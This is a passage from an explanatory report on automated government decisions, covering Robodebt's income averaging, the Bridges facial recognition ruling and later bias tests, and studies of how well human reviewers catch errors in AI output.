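| Earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed with no earnings | $0 | $5,200 |
| Earned $1,000 every fortnight, claimed all year and declared everything | $0 | $0 |
| Earned $400 every second fortnight, claimed all year and declared nothing | $1,300 | $0 |

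Averaging works for the second person, whose income never changed. It misses a real overpayment to the third person, because an average of $200 a fortnight is within the amount a claimant can earn before their benefit is reduced. People who claim benefits are often between jobs or in casual work, so the method was least reliable for the kind of people the department used it on.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,300 each. Not all of them paid, but the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly $2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023).

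According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator, the scheme had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government nevertheless kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019. That month the Federal Court made orders in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards an alleged debt. The orders declared the demand for payment invalid because the material before the decision-maker could not show that she owed the money. The government consented to the orders, so the court never held a full trial on how the scheme worked.

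Amato's argument resembled the one that defeated the English cap on legal aid fees, which was that no reasonable minister could have relied on the ministry's estimate. It did not need a general duty to inquire, which Australian law does not recognise. An average can suggest that someone may have been overpaid, and it might be a sensible reason to ask for payslips, but the department used it as proof of the debt.

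A class action settlement followed in 2020. The New Daily values it at $1.2 billion and RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* at $1.8 billion, probably because they count refunds and cancelled debts differently. In September 2026, parliament passed a bill concerning payments from a further Robodebt settlement, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*.

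### The checks that would have stopped it

In 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. She had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became part of a government scheme. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was also startled by how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal and how hastily they had introduced it. She found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

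Officials had an early chance to stop the scheme. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the department set out the scheme's main features in June 2014, in a document that identified no legal obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, sought its own legal advice and learned in November 2014, eight months before the scheme started, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) reports that by September 2017, after people had begun to question whether averaging was lawful, that department's lawyers were seeking advice to justify it.

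A simple test would have exposed the factual error. The department could have taken a random sample of old cases, obtained payslips for each, calculated the debt from actual fortnightly earnings, and compared it with the debt from averaging. A small sample would have been enough. If averaging gave the wrong debt in one case out of five, the chance of finding no errors in 30 cases would be 0.8 to the power of 30, or about 1 in 800. Working through the example of the person who worked for half the year is enough to show that averaging can produce a debt where none exists, but the sample would also have shown how often this happened.

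This was much easier than the research that Canada's prison service avoided, because validating a risk test requires knowing who reoffended after release, which can take years. In Australia, the answers were already in payslips and bank records. The department had no apparent reason not to check some of them before it sent out hundreds of thousands of demands.

The department also ignored evidence that emerged while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. Each decision was an independent check on a real case. To monitor its system properly, the department needed to count these decisions and check whether the same error affected people who had not appealed.

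Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these failures. It recommended that:

- proposals to government say whether they need a change in the law, and include any legal advice on that question
- departments document the assumptions and data behind the savings they expect from compliance schemes, so that the finance department can test them
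- officials consult frontline staff when they design new programmes, and test new schemes with recipients in mind
- Services Australia, the department's successor, identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention.

It also recommended that a department that receives draft legal advice should, within three months, either have the advice finalised or record why it decided not to.

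### Australia's slow reform of automated decisions

The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said people affected by automated decisions should have a clear route to a review. Departments should explain in plain language how their systems work and make the rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The commission suggested giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions for technical soundness, fairness and bias.

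Australia had no binding framework of this kind by March 2026, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's proposal *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, has published a guide to automated decisions since 2007, but agencies do not have to follow it. A December 2025 government policy requires impact assessments and monitoring, but only for AI, so it would not have covered Robodebt, which used fixed rules.

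That gap affects current systems. Chaney cites reports that the government uses an automated tool to calculate aged care support packages. An assessor examines the person and enters the results, but neither the assessor nor a reviewer can override the tool's calculation. The tool may rely on fixed rules rather than AI, and if so the policy does not apply. The type of software makes no difference to someone who receives too little care. A duty to investigate should therefore depend on how officials use an output and what happens if it is wrong, whatever technology produced it.

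In July 2026, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. The legal academic Fraser pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended this in July 2023.

Chaney introduced her own bill that September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks parliament, the bill would require agencies to assess risks before automating significant decisions, and to let a person override the result in high-risk uses. It would also create a public register of systems and allow the Ombudsman to audit them. Chaney's March paper had proposed that agencies also publish the results of the tests they run before using a system.

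## Bias testing and the facial recognition ruling of 2020

Ewert won because a Canadian statute required the prison service to check its information. In Britain, the public sector equality duty can work in a similar way. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the force had breached this duty by scanning crowds with facial recognition software without finding out whether it was biased by race or sex.

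### How the police scanned a crowd

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said police cameras had caught his face twice, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. The force used its system, AFR Locate, about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019. It ran on NeoFace Watch, software made by the Japanese company NEC, and worked like this:

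1. Officers compiled a watchlist of 400 to 800 people, mainly from custody photographs. It could include suspects, people wanted on warrants and missing people.
2. A camera on a van or pole filmed passers-by, and the software picked out each face.
3. The software turned the features of each face into numbers and compared them with the numbers for every face on the watchlist.
4. Each comparison produced a similarity score. If a score passed a set threshold, the software alerted an operator.
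5. The operator, a police officer, compared the two pictures. If they seemed to show the same person, officers nearby could stop that person.
6. If there was no match, the system immediately deleted the passer-by's image and measurements.

The manufacturer suggested a threshold, but the police could change it. A low threshold produces more false alerts, and a high one misses more of the people the police are looking for. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, so even a very low error rate would affect many people.

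### Why the first court saw no breach

Bridges lost his case in the High Court, *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019). He argued that the force's equality impact assessment, written in April 2017, ignored the possibility that the software would produce more false matches for women and people from ethnic minorities. The two judges said this argument had "an air of unreality". They found that the police had no specific reason to suspect bias when they began trialling the software, and that there was still no firm evidence of any.

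Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had written that bias was common in facial recognition systems, but he could not say whether NeoFace Watch was biased, because he had no access to the data NEC had used to train it. The judges also gave weight to an officer's review of every alert and to the force's continuing review of its results. They suggested that the police might wish to investigate further, but did not think the law had required them to.

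By that reasoning, a public body that never tests its software can defend itself by saying that no test has shown a problem. Ewert had faced the same obstacle in Canada's Federal Court of Appeal, which wanted him to prove that the prison service's tests were wrong.

### The duty to look for bias

The three appeal judges unanimously reversed the decision in August 2020. At paragraph 175 they set out six principles from earlier cases on the equality duty:

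1. A public body must fulfil the duty before and while it considers a policy.
2. It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind, and not as a box-ticking exercise.
3. It cannot delegate the duty.
4. The duty continues after the policy begins.
5. If the body lacks relevant material, it has to acquire it, which will often mean consulting the groups affected.
6. If the body has rigorously considered the effect on equality, it decides how much weight to give each factor.

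Under the fifth principle, the equality duty is a duty to inquire. The judges explained at paragraph 181 that an authority need not do the impossible, but must take reasonable steps to find out what it may not yet know about a policy's effects. The High Court had therefore "put the cart before the horse" by asking for evidence of bias first. The purpose of the duty is to stop an authority from accidentally overlooking information it should consider, and an authority that waits for someone else to find the bias may never consider it. The fact that this was a trial did not help the force. If anything, the judges thought, that made it more important to gather the information before or during the trial.

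The Court of Appeal gave three reasons at paragraph 185 why having an officer review each alert did not discharge the public sector equality duty. The duty concerns how an authority informs itself, so a safeguard built into the system cannot replace the inquiry. People also make mistakes, and criminal courts warn juries about how easily witnesses misidentify strangers. Most importantly, Bridges complained that the police had no information about bias in the software, and reviewing matches one at a time did not give them that information.

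Human review can also reduce the number of people a bias affects without removing the bias. Suppose the software falsely flags 40 women and 10 men from equally large groups, and the operator dismisses 80% of the false alerts for each sex. The police still wrongly stop eight women and two men, so women remain four times as likely to be stopped by mistake. Measuring how many errors reviewers actually catch requires experiments.

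### Why the police's own figures could not show bias

The police did have some statistics. Dominic Edgell, a constable, had gone through the alerts from deployments between mid-2017 and June 2018:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 | 290 |
| Correct alerts | 64 | 18 | 82 |
| False alerts | 124 | 84 | 208 |
| Share of alerts that were false | 66% | 82% | 72% |
| People scanned who were not on the watchlist | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

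Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias. Many of the women's false alerts came from two women on the watchlist whose faces were so generic that the software kept matching them to strangers. The supplier calls such a person a "lamb". This may well be part of the explanation, but the table cannot show whether the software treats men and women equally, because it leaves out everyone who walked past without causing an alert.

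The relevant measure is the false positive rate:

false positive rate for women = false alerts for women ÷ women scanned who were not on the watchlist

Women accounted for 84 of the 208 false alerts in Edgell's figures. Without knowing the share of women in the crowd, nobody can tell from those figures which sex the software misidentified more often. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people who were not on a watchlist. If half were women, the software falsely flagged 0.17% of the women and 0.25% of the men. If only 20,000 were women, it falsely flagged 0.42% of the women and 0.16% of the men. The two rates are equal if women made up about 40% of the crowd.

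The share of alerts that were false does not show whether the software was biased by sex either, because that share depends on the base rate, as it does with a fraud model. If few wanted women were in the crowd, most alerts for women would be false even if the software was equally accurate for both sexes.

Edgell's figures on ethnicity also left out the ethnic makeup of the people scanned. He classified 98.5% of the false alerts as "white north European", which leaves about three for everyone else. The software would seem to flag other groups too rarely if they made up 5% of the people scanned, since their proportionate share would be about ten false alerts, but three times too often if they made up 0.5%, since their share would be one. Even with that information, three alerts would be too few to support a conclusion.

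The Court of Appeal accepted that the force could not recover the missing numbers, because it deleted the faces of passers-by to protect their privacy. But the judges said the software might still have a built-in bias that needed testing, and noted that Edgell was not a technical expert. Jain had already told the High Court that a proper study would compare scores for men and women whether or not they caused an alert. A force can do that with volunteers, without keeping the faces of passers-by. A benefits department has less excuse for not testing, because it normally keeps every claim, though it may not know the claimants' ethnicity.

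### The manufacturer's confidential data

The police also relied on Paul Roberts, who worked for a subsidiary of NEC. He told the court that NEC had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities. The exact make-up and sources of the data were commercially sensitive, so NEC would not release them. Jain replied that nobody could rule out bias from such a general description.

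The judges declined to decide which of them was right. They faulted the force for obtaining Roberts's statement only after Bridges sued, and for never trying to satisfy itself about bias "either directly or by way of independent verification". They said NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not enable the police to meet a duty that they could not delegate. Before signing a contract for a confidential model, a deployer should therefore secure the right to test it or have it tested.

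Both sides probably overstated the importance of the training data. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women can still make more mistakes with one sex. A deployer can also measure a model's error rates by testing it on faces outside its training data, without knowing how the developer trained it.

### What the court left open

The judges did not find that NeoFace Watch was biased. Bridges had not claimed that it was, and the Court of Appeal's press summary notes that there was no clear evidence of it. They also set no minimum accuracy, no maximum gap between groups and no method of testing. They granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and the force did not appeal. (Bridges also won on privacy, because the force's rules left officers too much choice over where to use the system and whom to put on the watchlist, and on a flawed data protection assessment. He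 failed to show that its use was disproportionate.)

Under the sixth principle, a force that tests its software, finds a gap between groups and considers it rigorously can still use the software without breaching this duty. It might be liable for discrimination under other parts of the Equality Act, but that separate claim would require evidence of the software's effects.

Lawyers had linked the equality duty to *Tameside* before *Bridges*. In *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) say the court in *Bridges* applied an arguably stricter test. Under *Tameside*, an authority may decide how far to inquire, as long as its choice is rational. In *Bridges*, the court asked whether the police had done all they reasonably could, and looked closely at the data they had used and who had analysed it.

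Maxwell and Tomlinson see the ruling as part of a trend, along with *Ewert* and a Dutch case about SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud. The Dutch government would not disclose how SyRI worked, so the court in The Hague could not tell whether it discriminated, and counted that unresolved risk against the government. The claimants in all these cases could point to a credible risk of bias. Maxwell and Tomlinson note that it is less clear how much a public body must do when its system is novel and there is no evidence of bias in similar ones.

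### Tests with volunteers

In August 2021, a year after the ruling, the Metropolitan Police obtained funding to test NEC's software. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested it for the Met and South Wales Police. According to a Met statement that Sims quotes in a security magazine, when the Met used a threshold of 0.6, the software correctly recognised 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly matched 0.017% of the others, or about one in 6,000.

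The biometrics news site ID Tech reports that differences between groups were not statistically significant at a threshold of 0.6, but that a significant imbalance against Black people appeared at 0.58 and below. Equal treatment therefore depended on a setting that the police control. The absence of false alerts at 0.64 does not rule out bias, although ID Tech concludes that it does. If the true rate of false alerts is one in 6,000, a tester needs about 60,000 people from a group to expect ten, so a smaller test may miss a difference. The software could also fail to recognise wanted people from some groups more often than others.

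### Searches of stored photographs

Police also use facial recognition after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown person with custody photographs. Forces have been able to run these searches on the Police National Database since 2013. They run about 25,000 a month against its roughly 19 million custody images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The Home Office did not commission independent tests of the software, made by Cognitec, until the winter of 2023, more than three years after *Bridges*.

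The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the tests, which used photographs of 401 volunteers of known sex, age and ethnicity, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory added about 180,000 custody images, divided equally between men and women of three ethnic groups. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who had a picture in the database and 3,914 for people who did not. It therefore knew how many searches it had run for each demographic group. South Wales Police had lacked such a count, which is needed to calculate each group's error rate.

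| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, everyone | White people | Asian people | Black people | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

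The false match rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a match. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so a test that compared only ethnic groups would have missed most of the problem. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. No threshold in the table both found nearly everyone and gave every group the same rates of false and correct matches.

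A false match here harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look similar to the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory estimated which groups those people would come from if the police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would make up 9% of the wrong top matches.

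The Home Office said the setting police use finds the right person, if they are in the database, in over 99% of searches. The laboratory's figures suggest this setting is a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, or no threshold at all. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year, and that forces had argued successfully against a measure to correct it. According to a digest of the story by Briefly, the National Police Chiefs' Council had ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order a month later. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of getting fewer leads. The council and the Home Office would not say what the threshold is now.

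That fall is weak evidence of lost leads, because the 56% included false matches. In the laboratory's test at 0.7, about a third of the searches for people who weren't in the database produced a match. Real searches often use poor CCTV pictures, though, so the higher threshold probably lost some correct matches too. The equality duty allows the police to value those leads highly, but only after rigorously considering the effect on the people the software wrongly picks out.

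In response, the Home Office stressed that trained staff check every result, and police reissued their guidance. After *Bridges*, those checks alone would not satisfy the duty to find out about bias, though they may be a relevant safeguard now that the tests have measured it. The Home Office also bought replacement software from another company, Idemia. According to another Home Office *Summary* (2025), that software has settings at which it is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. The data protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told it about the bias earlier (ICO, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

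### A borrowed threshold in Essex

Essex Police began using live facial recognition regularly in August 2024, with software from a different company, Corsight. Campaigners quoted in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* noticed that the force had promised fair results at a threshold of "0.6 or above". That figure came from the tests of NEC's software. The laboratory warns against comparing thresholds between companies because each company's software calculates similarity scores differently. A deployer therefore has no evidence that a threshold tested on another product will give fair results on the one it uses.

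Essex then commissioned two studies of its own system, one from the University of Cambridge and one from the laboratory. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that both found the software better at recognising Black men on the watchlist than anyone else on it. The difference was statistically significant in the Cambridge study but not in the laboratory's. Neither study found that the software disproportionately misidentified people who were not on the watchlist.

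Essex Police paused its deployments when it received the Cambridge results. It waited three months for the second study, consulted the police's chief scientific adviser and an ethics committee, and settled on a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale. This is much closer to what *Bridges* requires than anything South Wales Police had done, although Essex had already used the system for many months. Essex plans to monitor the software by reviewing alerts and their outcomes, but, like Edgell, it will not learn from those reviews how often the software wrongly flags people in each group. It will therefore need to repeat the controlled tests when the software changes.

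### Later court rulings

The next major challenge to live facial recognition failed in April 2026. One of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, is a Black community worker whom the Met's system had matched to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court upheld the Met's policy because it set clear enough limits on where officers could use the system and whom they could look for.

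The claimants had not relied on the equality duty, so the court did not examine whether the Met had tested its software adequately. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The claimants have been raising money for an appeal.

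Courts have also limited how much monitoring the equality duty requires. In another 2026 case, according to Solicitors Journal's *ACN v Secretary of State*, the High Court rejected a bisexual asylum seeker's argument that the Home Office had to collect statistics on how it accommodated LGBT+ people. A public body therefore does not have to gather figures on every group its policies might affect. A claimant would have a better chance challenging a kind of software that experts already know is prone to bias, as Bridges did.

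## Whether human review catches machine errors

According to the letter refusing Kémy Adé permanent residence, an officer had verified all the generated content. South Wales Police relied on an officer to compare the two faces in every alert. Deployers often test software less when they have such checks, because they expect the reviewer to catch its mistakes. The Court of Appeal held that reviewing alerts one at a time could not replace an inquiry into bias, but it did not have to decide how many mistakes reviewers catch. Researchers have since studied that question among benefits caseworkers, doctors and child protection teams.

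### Why reviewers accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers first noticed it among aircraft crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) describes two kinds of mistake it causes. A commission error means following a wrong output, for example by copying an invented job into a refusal letter. An omission error means missing something because the system did not mention it. If a summary leaves out a medical report, nothing in the summary will look wrong, and the officer may never open the report.

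The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, heavy workloads also increase automation bias, even among people who do not much trust the system. Having too little to do appears to increase it too.

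The opposite failure is unjustified distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that people make worse decisions when they follow a system's advice too often or too rarely. The same person can go from trusting too much to trusting too little. In an older experiment that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, people trusted an automated aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one.

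Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and overriding it when it doesn't. It can make a fair system unfair. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 100 honest claimants in each of two equally large groups. If officials clear 80 of them in one group and 60 in the other, they wrongly refuse 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second, a disparity that a bias test of the model alone would miss.

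### The Dutch studies of public decisions

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc provided early evidence on public officials through three experiments in the Netherlands between February 2020 and February 2021, with 2,854 participants in total. In the first, participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they saw a human resources officer's written evaluation and a number predicting the teacher's performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had. The two groups followed the number about equally often, so there was no sign of automation bias.

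The second experiment also varied the teachers' names. Some participants saw three traditionally Dutch names, while others saw a traditionally Moroccan name for the teacher with the lowest prediction. Participants were more likely to act on the low prediction when that teacher had a Moroccan name, a pattern called selective adherence. They did this whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

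In the third experiment, civil servants followed the algorithm less than they followed the human expert, and they did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute these results to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had just received heavy news coverage. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that included nationality as a factor in selecting applicants for scrutiny.

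These results are less reassuring for a deployer than they look. The experiments tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. An official who accepts wrong advice equally often from both shows no automation bias on that measure but still lets the errors through. Most participants also had little experience of AI in 2020. Kazim and Tomlinson think automation bias may become significant once officials get used to such systems and lose their initial scepticism.

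Other studies suggest that people's existing views affect which advice they take. In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explanations made no difference. Reviewers like these may catch an error that surprises them, but probably not one they would have made themselves. A study of real bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges with access to risk scores set harsher conditions than recommended more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

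### What happens when the advice is wrong

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for benefits such as food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules without looking anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53% to 100%.

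Caseworkers in the control group got 49% of the questions right. The best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, raised that by 27 percentage points, and the worst raised it by 8. The table shows the results for the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion |
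|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |
| 4 easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| 11 medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| 20 hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

A wrong suggestion halved the caseworkers' accuracy. It did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer correctly without help, although there were only four easy questions. The caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting about a third of the hard questions wrong even with a chatbot that was always right. They could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.04) with its actual accuracy.

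The real product that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. If caseworkers used a chatbot with that accuracy, at the rates in the table's first row they would get 0.85 × 73% + 0.15 × 19%, or about 65%, of their answers right, which is much better than the 38% they get right alone but worse than the chatbot. When the chatbot is wrong, clients would be better off with a caseworker who had not seen its suggestion.

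The same arithmetic applies to bias. The chatbot could raise caseworkers' average accuracy across all clients while lowering it for a small group. If the chatbot were right only 20% of the time for that group, caseworkers would give those clients correct answers about 30% of the time, compared with 38% without it.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning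 than the other half. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three averaged about 28 points. Because every doctor could consult ChatGPT, the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make doctors more watchful. 72 doctors with AI training did a similar task, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A deployer could copy this cheaply, but if the other models make the same mistakes, the light will be green on a wrong answer, and reviewers may check it even less.

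### A risk score that helped child protection teams

Human judgment combined well with a risk score when social workers in a Colorado county decided which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial there from November 2020 to March 2022 with 4,681 children. A team of about five people discussed each report. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

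Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. An index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). These teams investigated no more families overall, but they chose better which ones to investigate. They did not simply follow the score, and Grimon and Mills estimate that doing so would have worked less well.

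Several features of the process may explain this. The model relied mainly on the family's history with the agency and did not use the new allegation, so the social workers had important information that the model lacked. They heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Their training included examples of when not to follow the score, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, who needs an investigation however low the score is. They also had to reach a unanimous decision. Grimon and Mills did not vary these features separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

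The caseworkers in Los Angeles had none of these advantages. They answered alone and could check the chatbot only against their memory. Officials who review AI summaries are somewhere in between, because they can check the original file but opening it takes time.

### What laboratory tasks can show about real caseloads

Experiments with planted errors can show that people miss machine mistakes they would not have made on their own, and which conditions make this worse. These experiments do not reliably predict how often reviewers in a particular office will miss errors.

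One reason is that the participants often have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Where studies of such experts did find automation bias, it was much weaker.

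Expertise only partly protects reviewers from machine errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

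Errors are also far more common in these experiments than they should be in any system a department would buy. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which established the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. An official who sees one error in 200 files may become less watchful than the radiologists were, or may find the rare error more striking.

There is still little evidence from real work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show how many errors they caught. Staff may also stop using a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the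 Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

### Testing the official and the system together

A deployer that relies on human review therefore has to test its own officials using the system, and compare them with officials working alone. Three rates determine how many decisions are wrong after review:

final error rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that officials fail to correct) + (share of outputs that are right × share of those that officials make wrong)

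Suppose 10% of a system's outputs are wrong, and the officials who review them correct 60% of the wrong outputs but introduce errors into 3% of the correct ones. The final error rate is 4% + 2.7%, or 6.7%. If the same officials make mistakes in 5% of cases without the system, using it has made decisions less accurate, even though they corrected most of its errors.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a test of this kind with Colorado's labour department. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims drafted follow-up questions to claimants and employers on past cases. They produced 788 drafts, using a language model in some weeks but not in others, in random order. Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

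| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Model alone and the questions originally sent | Reviewers preferred the model's in 54% of pairs and the originals in 31% |
| Official with model and model alone | Reviewers strongly preferred the official's edited version |
| Official with model and official alone | No significant difference in quality, and only 4 seconds saved on average |
| Official alone in the trial and the questions originally sent | Reviewers preferred the trial version in 56% of pairs and the originals in 26% |

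The second row supports human review, because the officials improved the model's drafts. They used only 22% of them unchanged and almost never discarded one entirely. But the third row shows that they did just as well without the model.

The last row shows that the officials also beat the old files without any help. They may have been more skilled than average, had more time than usual, or taken more care because researchers were watching. The model therefore has to be compared with officials working alone under the same conditions. A department that had compared it only with its old files would have wrongly concluded that it was an improvement. Asking staff would not have revealed the problem either, since all eight rated the tool as useful.

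The trial was small, and the department chose who took part. The model did seem to help two officials, who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Magesh and colleagues think it could be more useful during a backlog, when departments hire many inexperienced people. A deployer that wants to use a system this way should test it with new staff under realistic time pressure.

A test also needs enough wrong outputs to measure how often officials catch them. If 2% of summaries contain a serious error, a sample of 500 will contain only about ten. A deployer can add errors to past cases, where a missed error harms nobody, and record the catch rate for different groups of applicants to detect selective adherence.

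Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who relies too heavily on an automated prompt may breach the Tameside duty by failing to learn the relevant facts, though no court had applied the duty to automation bias when they wrote. A department that defends its system in court by pointing to human review would be in a stronger position if it had figures on how well its reviewers perform.

How often staff override a system's outputs is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. If officials change 1% of a system's summaries, the summaries may be excellent or the officials may not be reading them. DWP's random control group avoids part of this problem, because staff cannot defer to a flag they don't know about. That does not work for summaries, because the official has to see what the system wrote. Instead, the deployer can take a random sample of cases, have a second person decide each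 one from the original file without seeing the summary, and compare the two decisions. It should repeat this after launch, since error rates can rise, as they did with the Home Office's asylum summaries.

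## Model cards and other documents from developers, 2018 to 2026

Before testing a system on its own cases, a deployer can read what the developer has published about the system. Two proposals from 2018 set the pattern for these documents. One was for datasheets, which describe the data a developer used to train or test a model, and the other was for model cards, which describe the model itself.

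Electronics manufacturers publish a datasheet for each component, with its performance under different test conditions. Timnit Gebru and other computer scientists suggested doing the same for datasets. Good documentation explains who labelled the data, what instructions and pay the labellers received, and how often they agreed with each other. These details can matter a great deal to a deployer. For example, a fraud model trained on claims that officials had refused has learned to predict refusals, including the mistaken ones.

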